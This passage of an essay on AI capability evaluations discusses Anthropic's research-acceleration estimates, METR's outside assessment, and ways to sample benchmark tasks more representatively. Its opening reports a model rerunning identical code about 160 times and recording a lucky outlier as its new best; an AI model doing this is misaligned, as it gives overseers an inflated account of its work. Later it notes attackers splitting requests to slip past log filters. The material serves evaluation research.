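The research tasks leave out most of the skills that make a researcher useful over a longer period. Employees reported that Mythos Preview was weak at managing ambiguous work over a week, judging which ideas were worth pursuing, and checking its own results. In one case, it finished an optimization, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as its new best. A test that keeps the best result would reward this behavior. High scores on the suite therefore overstated the model's ability to replace a researcher.

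Anthropic's survey of 16 employees was a weak substitute. In its review of the February report, METR pointed out that when employees were asked how likely Opus 4.6 was to become able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest answer they could choose was "<50%". All 16 could choose that answer whether they thought the chance was 1% or 49%. Anthropic had also followed up only with the five employees who gave more worrying answers. METR found no sign of strong pressure, but thought this selective follow-up could bias the answers toward low risk.

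In the April survey, one of 18 employees thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that further discussion would have lowered these figures.

### Measuring the pace of research

Anthropic also began to measure its rate of progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fitted one straight line to its best models' scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after that date. For Mythos Preview the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three recent models marked the break. Anthropic said that benchmark selection was its greatest uncertainty and that most of its benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

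Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI had not doubled the pace. In interviews, the people involved attributed the gains to human research, but the details were too sensitive to publish. Employees estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic calculated that doubling the overall pace would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain.

Outsiders disagreed with parts of this. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that doubling the pace takes a much smaller gain than 40-fold. Training compute continues to grow at its old rate, so methods have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If researchers' labor and computing power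 for experiments matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to

√(labor × experiment compute)

and effective labor has to increase by a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at about 12 on average. That is enough by Cotra's calculation and far too little by Anthropic's from April.

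METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside check so far. Over eleven weeks, METR examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's main estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

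The assessment is broader than any task suite, but the main public evidence for it still comes from benchmarks. Scores on Anthropic's index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that this interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from other developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. If its earlier rate of progress had been 36% higher than recorded, the ratio of 1.9 would also fall to 1.4.

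The choice of models also affects the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. Recent internal models make a lasting acceleration more likely, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR also relied on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, that the redactions made the work harder to check, and that the redacted details could help competitors go faster.

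The assessment exposes a flaw in the earlier reasoning about employees. In the spring, METR had objected that AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing researchers, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. In April, Anthropic acknowledged this possibility but considered it unlikely. By October, METR estimated that the pace of research had doubled, even though AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. The graded tasks had overstated how well models could replace researchers, and the models' inability to replace them was weak evidence that research would not speed up.

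Anthropic had stronger models by October than in April, so METR's result doesn't prove that the April judgment was wrong. But it does raise the question of whether Anthropic has crossed the newer threshold, in the July version of its policy. That threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase to be plausibly attributable to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic said in early November that it might cross it imminently.

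### Errors on record

There appears to be no documented case in which a developer cleared a model because it failed convenient tasks and later evidence showed that the model had the dangerous capability. This is only weak reassurance, because developers have little reason to retest old models with better methods, and much of the evidence behind recent judgments is private.

The documented errors are of other kinds. Anthropic's February report stated that no survey participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one participant had never directly answered the question. METR still agreed with the report's conclusion. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that its software had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6, and its earlier determinations stood. It also dropped a set of short computational biology tasks because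 their instructions and scoring had problems, and said the tasks had played only a very limited role.

The post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an error that changed a published risk rating but was unrelated to task selection. Anthropic retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that some of its automated filters had not been working as intended for eleven months.

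Other problems lie in the argument or its presentation. According to Brinsa, the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, while the public version said only that AI had not yet doubled the pace. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's published wording was defensible, but it did not show how close the estimate was to the threshold.

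Developers reply that convenient tasks were meant as early warnings, or that they were only part of the evidence. Anthropic describes AI research as its "early proxy" for automated research in other fields, and METR thinks this is probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. The order of events partly supports the early-warning reply. Models began passing AISI's expert hacking exercises about a year before one took over the simulated network. Most of Anthropic's AI-research tests had saturated by February 2026, eight months before METR judged that AI was the main cause of a roughly doubled pace.

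Nobody could have predicted either interval from the scores, so passing an early-warning test is a reason to have a more demanding test ready. Anthropic had trials and an expert panel for biology, but for AI research its main evidence after the warning was a survey of 16 of its own employees.

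## How could tasks be sampled better?

An evaluator designing a new test can avoid much of this trouble by deciding what the tasks should represent before collecting any. Some remedies must be applied at that stage, but others can improve an existing benchmark.

### Quotas from a threat model

For a dangerous capability, the evaluator can start from a threat model, such as one of the risk models in the safety case template for hacking. The evaluator then lists the types of task the threat model involves and sets a quota for each, meaning how many tasks of that type the benchmark will include. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for building customized tests, likewise starts from an organization's own objectives.

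Suppose the threat comes from amateurs who break into small companies, and the evaluator can afford 100 tasks. The shares of real break-ins in this table are invented, and the upper limits are 95% limits on the model's success rate if it fails every task of that type:

| Route into the company | Share of real break-ins | Proportional quota | Upper limit | Equal quota | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
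| Stolen or guessed passwords | 40% | 40 | 7% | 20 | 14% |
| Known software flaws | 30% | 30 | 10% | 20 | 14% |
| Badly configured servers | 15% | 15 | 18% | 20 | 14% |
| Deceptive emails | 10% | 10 | 26% | 20 | 14% |
| New software flaws | 5% | 5 | 45% | 20 | 14% |

Proportional quotas suit a claim about the average break-in but are a poor choice for an inability argument, because an attacker can choose the type of attack the model is best at. With only five tasks on new software flaws, a model that fails all five might still succeed at up to 45% of such attacks. Equal quotas lower that limit to 14%. An evaluator who also wants the average can weight each type's result by its share of real break-ins.

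Making the table takes specialists' time and good records of past attacks. The table will leave out routes that nobody thought of, as will the records any attacks that nobody noticed. But critics can dispute a quota in a published table, which is hard to do when the developer has only called the tasks "hacking".

### A list from the labor market

For claims about paid work, the US Department of Labor has already made a list. Its O\*NET database describes the tasks in each occupation. Unlike GDPval's developers, who left the choice of tasks to professionals, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, started from the task descriptions themselves and narrowed them in stages:

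| Stage | O\*NET tasks left |
|---|---|
| Full database | 18,786 |
| GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time | 11,768 |
| GPT-5 could write enough usable examples | 11,536 |
| Workers had evaluated at least one example by July 2026 | 6,648 |

GPT-5 wrote six examples of each task, each about 150 words long. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation first confirmed that an example was realistic and representative. They then rated answers from five of 41 AI models from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without edits. The results cover 60,845 ratings of 12,078 examples.

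The workers judged 60% of the answers at least minimally sufficient, 50% at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% better than that. The share judged at least minimally sufficient ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. Making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only about 7 percentage points. When Mertens and colleagues applied the same analysis to METR's earlier software and research tasks, the curve relating success to task length was four times as steep.

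Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI capability at work is improving across tasks of all lengths at once, rather than at one length after another. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continued, the rate would reach 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030, a projection they regard as an upper bound.

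The length of O\*NET task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, compared with 3.6 months for METR's latest tasks. This difference doesn't mean that progress is slower on METR's tasks, because success on the O\*NET tasks falls so slowly with task length that a gain of about 2 percentage points doubles the length. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the gain in success rate, which was 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

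Workers picked tasks from a list for their occupation, so the sample isn't random. But they covered 58% of the eligible tasks, which limits the bias. By Meng's formula, a correlation of 0.05 between selection and success would shift the score by about 2 points here, compared with 25 points in the earlier example, where the benchmark covered 1% of the domain.

The earlier stages probably matter more. GPT-4's screening removed tasks where AI seemed of little use. The examples also had to be self-contained and need only a text answer, which excludes work that involves opening files or going back and forth with colleagues. The 60% therefore describes self-contained written work, and Mertens and colleagues don't claim it covers all human work. They also limited answers to 700 words, which may have lowered some scores. All the models date from August 2025 or earlier.

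During quality control, the researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible time estimates.

### Random draws within task types

Once the evaluator has a list of task types, the next step is to draw tasks at random within each type. *Randomly Parallel Tests*, an annotated bibliography by Foster and Palmer, traces this idea to the psychometrician Frederic Lord, who described both simple and stratified random draws of test questions in 1955. An earlier version by Foster gives a practical example from 1974. P. L. Emerson had a pool of about 500 questions, roughly 50 for each chapter of a textbook, and a computer drew five from each chapter to make a different final exam for every student. Emerson found that this cost no more than ordinary testing.

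Stratified draws also improve precision. Suppose half of a domain's tasks are tidy and half are messy, and a model passes 80% of the tidy ones and 30% of the messy ones. With 100 tasks from a simple random draw, the standard error is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 5.0 points.

With 50 tasks of each kind, chance can no longer change the mixture, and the standard error is

√[(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 200] ≈ 4.3 points.

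A simple random draw would need about 134 tasks to match that.

The main drawback is that the pool must be much larger than the benchmark. Lord suggested 10 to 40 times as many questions as any one test uses. Someone evaluating hacking ability could avoid building such a pool by drawing from a public catalogue of known software flaws and building test systems only for the flaws drawn. Some of those flaws will be too expensive or difficult to rebuild. Suppose the evaluator draws 60 flaws and rebuilds 45, and the model exploits 9 of those. Its success rate is 20% on the 45, but it could be from 15% to 40% on all 60, depending on how many of the other 15 it could exploit. Replacing those 15 with flaws that are easier to rebuild would hide this uncertainty without reducing it.

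After drawing the sample, the evaluator also has to avoid dropping tasks because they are too easy or too hard. The testing specialist Jason Millman objected in 1974 to choosing questions by their difficulty, because it destroys the random selection. He did accept difficulty statistics as a reason to remove faulty questions. By that rule, an AI evaluator may delete a task with a broken grader but must keep a sound task that every model passes.

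### Tasks from templates

A developer can also define a domain by the rules that generate its tasks. In separate 1968 papers, H. G. Osburn and Wells Hively and colleagues proposed this for school-style tests. They used "item forms", each with a fixed structure, parts that vary, and rules for filling in those parts. An item form for subtraction might ask for the difference between two three-digit numbers, with the larger one first. The rules specify every possible question in advance, which answers Loevinger's objection that nobody can index unwritten questions. According to Osburn, a score on a random sample of these questions is then an unbiased estimate of the score on all the questions the rules can generate.

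Hively and colleagues tried this with arithmetic tests for the Job Corps, a US training program for young people. Trainees had been skipping the lessons, taking the test, asking about their mistakes and immediately retaking the same test. The new system drew one question at random from each item form, so every attempt used different questions. By Foster and Palmer's account, the test was highly reliable, but there were doubts about how well scores generalized to the domains. Foster and Palmer are enthusiastic about the method and work for Caveon, a testing company that sells a product based on the same idea.

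Templates save money when a test needs many questions. Gierl and Lai (2013), in *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*, cite an estimate of $1,500 to $2,500 for each question that specialists write individually. At that price, a bank of 2,000 questions costs $3 million to $5 million. In their example, a computer varies the patient's age, sex, pain, symptoms and test results in a medical question about hernias. The values have to make sense together medically, so specialists still do much of the work. Simple templates with few variable parts tend to produce questions so alike that test developers call them "clones".

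In AI evaluations, tasks cloned from the same template form a task family. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 hacking tasks from 10 templates by changing the passwords, machine names and network layouts, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 tasks then provide about as much information about hacking in general as 20 independent tasks would. In arithmetic, where ten templates might cover the whole domain, the evaluator could treat all 1,000 tasks as a random sample.

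Templates also miss whatever their writers didn't think to vary. A hacking template may produce thousands of networks, each with one planted flaw and no defenders. Language models can write more varied tasks from a description, as GPT-5 did for Mertens and colleagues, but then nobody can state the rule that generated them.

### Logs of real use

An AI company's conversation records are a real list of tasks that the company can sample at random. Mertens and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Appel and colleagues and by Tomlinson and colleagues, that matched AI conversations to O\*NET tasks to learn what people use AI for. A company could use the same kind of matching to set quotas for a benchmark, or turn a random sample of requests into benchmark tasks.

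Sampling tasks from users' requests would suit a claim about how well a model serves its current users. For example, if 30% of requests to a coding assistant ask it to repair existing code, 30% of the benchmark's tasks could be repairs. But turning a request into a task takes a lot of work, because most requests come without a correct answer and many depend on private files. The company that runs the assistant also needs a lawful way to use its customers' conversations.

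People mostly ask for things they think the model can do, so usage logs underrepresent work it can't do yet. As a model improves, people will ask it for harder things, so its success rate on real use could stay the same or even fall.

Logs are even less informative about rare misuse. If one conversation in a million involves a serious attempt at a cyberattack, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one, and collecting 100 such attempts would require around 100 million conversations. A company can filter for suspicious conversations, but the filter will find mainly the kinds of misuse its designers expected. Careful attackers may also split a request into innocent-looking parts or use a downloaded model, which leaves no record with its developer. Because an attack's absence from the logs is only weak evidence that a model couldn't help with it, a threat model is a better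 starting point for choosing tasks.

### Reweighting existing tasks

Evaluators often have to work with a benchmark that someone else built. If they know how its mixture of tasks differs from the domain's, they can correct the score by poststratification:

weighted score = Σ (share of the domain × pass rate on that type)

Suppose a benchmark has 80% tidy tasks and 20% messy ones, while the domain has half of each. The model from the earlier example passes 80% of the tidy tasks and 30% of the messy ones.

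Ordinary score = 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%

Weighted score = 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

The correction takes only a few minutes if the evaluator has the task-by-task results, but it makes the estimate less precise. With 100 tasks, half of the weighted score depends on just 20 messy ones. The score's standard error is therefore 5.6 points, compared with 4.3 if half the tasks were messy. With only 20% messy tasks, the evaluator would need 169 tasks to get the same precision as 100 tasks split evenly.

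The domain shares are often the hardest part to determine. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter, defines the ideal weight of a task as its social relevance, such as the probability that the model will encounter it in real use. Nobody knows these probabilities for most domains, but an evaluator can at least report how much the score depends on them. In the example, the score is 65% if messy tasks make up 30% of the domain, and 45% if they make up 70%.

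No weight can make up for a type of task that the benchmark lacks. Suppose that 40% of the domain is tidy, 40% is messy, and 20% consists of projects in which the model has to negotiate with people. The benchmark has no negotiation tasks. The score for the whole domain is then

0.4 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% + 0.2 × *x* = 44% + 0.2*x*

where *x* is the model's unknown pass rate on negotiation. The answer could be anything from 44% to 64%, and the results on the other tasks can't narrow it unless the evaluator assumes some relationship between them and negotiation. The only way to find out is to write some negotiation tasks.

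Reweighting also can't correct a bias within a type of task. If the benchmark's messy tasks are easier than real messy work, giving them more weight still leaves the score too high.

### Predicting the full score from a few tasks

Running a large benchmark in full can be expensive, so researchers have developed ways to choose a small subset of tasks that predicts the full score. *DISCO* (2025) describes the usual method. Researchers start with results from a group of source models that have already been tested on the whole benchmark. They use these to choose the subset and to learn how results on it relate to the full score. They then test new models on only the subset.

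*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this approach to safety benchmarks. One of its methods ranks tasks by Fisher information, which measures how precisely a task's result indicates a model's ability, and keeps the highest-ranked ones. The procedure first discards tasks on which the models' results hardly vary, since these don't help tell the models apart.

A subset of tasks chosen to predict existing models' scores can underestimate a stronger model. Suppose a benchmark has 500 easy tasks that every existing model passes, 300 medium tasks on which they differ, and 200 hard tasks that they all fail. A subset of the medium tasks predicts these models' scores well. A new model that passes all of the medium tasks would get a predicted score of 80%, because every earlier model failed the hard tasks, but its true score could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. In a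 test for dangerous capabilities, success on the discarded hard tasks would be the first sign of danger.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, who found that methods based on item response theory or on models' confidence get worse when new models outperform the old ones. Most variants also did worse than choosing tasks at random and applying a regression. It is therefore safer to use a random subset that includes some tasks no model has passed, and to occasionally run the strongest models on the full benchmark.

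*Scales++* (2025) chooses the subset based on properties of the tasks themselves, so it doesn't depend on earlier models. A language model first analyzes every task. This adds computation at the start, but the savings grow with the number of models tested. If the analysis takes one model call per task for 10,000 tasks, and 20 models each take a subset of 100, the total is 12,000 calls instead of the 200,000 needed to run every model on every task.

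Some published accuracy figures for subset methods may be too high. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) notes that earlier work compared predictions with a full score that included the subset's tasks, so any method's prediction becomes perfect once the subset contains every task. The paper instead tests predictions on tasks withheld from the method. Even a perfect prediction of the full score would reproduce any bias in how the benchmark's developers chose their tasks.

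### Keeping tasks secret

Secret tasks can't leak into training data, at least not directly. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a program that tests models on private data. Organizations can contribute an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, then learn how well leading models do. Developers can submit models to compare them with others, and NIST publishes the results. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the program will focus at first on models that process both images and text.

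The program began with three tests (on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos) and results from one model. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tests. In the early phases, it will choose data providers partly by how easy their tests are to add, so the tasks, though secret, will still be partly a convenience sample. NIST's *FAQs* therefore warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

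Keeping tasks secret also becomes less effective with repeated use, because a developer who submits many versions of a model can learn from the scores alone which changes help on the hidden tasks. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter describes a defense called the Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, so developers learn almost nothing from most submissions.

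The chapter distinguishes hiding the tasks from hiding the distribution they come from. Replacing the tasks every month, as some benchmarks do, makes old leaks useless. But if each new set comes from the same narrow distribution, developers can train for that kind of task without seeing the current ones. The chapter recommends hiding the distribution too and publishing stand-ins for it, although hiding it makes it harder for readers to judge whether the tasks represent the domain. Better sampling reduces the need to hide the distribution, because training for a distribution that matches real use also improves performance in real use.

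*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends withholding part of a test set and comparing scores on the public and private parts. Developers can generate training data that resembles the released tasks, so evaluators need to withhold a large share to reduce contamination substantially. The comparison works best if the evaluator splits the tasks at random. METR did not split its tasks at random, which made Opus 4.6's shorter time horizon on the private tasks hard to interpret.

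### What a report should state

Official guidance has so far focused on running tests and reporting scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. In comments on the draft, researchers at Princeton describe its first two practices as defining objectives and then selecting benchmarks that meet them. That order is right, but it helps only if a suitable benchmark exists. The best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science explicitly excludes building evaluations and interpreting their results, the two stages where task sampling matters most.

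ISED recommends that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals, to show how much the score might change with a different set of similar questions. Readers can't tell what "similar" means unless the report explains where the questions came from. For an invented hacking benchmark, the explanation could be short:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Domain | Break-ins at companies with fewer than 100 employees, by attackers without security training |
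| Source of tasks | Random draw of 120 from 2,400 incident records, with a quota for each route |
| Exclusions | 20 incidents that were too expensive to rebuild, and all attacks made by telephone |
| Task families | 100 tasks in 45 families |
| Fixed facets | One scaffold, one automated grader, and 50 million tokens per run |

The report also has to say whether its interval describes benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy.

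With task-by-task results, readers can check these statements, reweight the score for their own domain, adjust the interval for task families, and compare two models on the same tasks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish such data by default, including each task's content, the test conditions, the model's responses and the scores. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 tasks. Each record keeps the original task separate from the exact input the model received, so readers can see what the evaluator changed.

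Publishing everything would spoil secret tasks and could help attackers. ISED suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. For dangerous material, it suggests that evaluators describe how they made and checked the dataset and perhaps publish synthetic examples. Evaluators could also release a table with a code number for each task, its type and family, and the result of every run. Readers could then reweight the results, compute clustered standard errors and do most variance analyses without seeing the text of any task.
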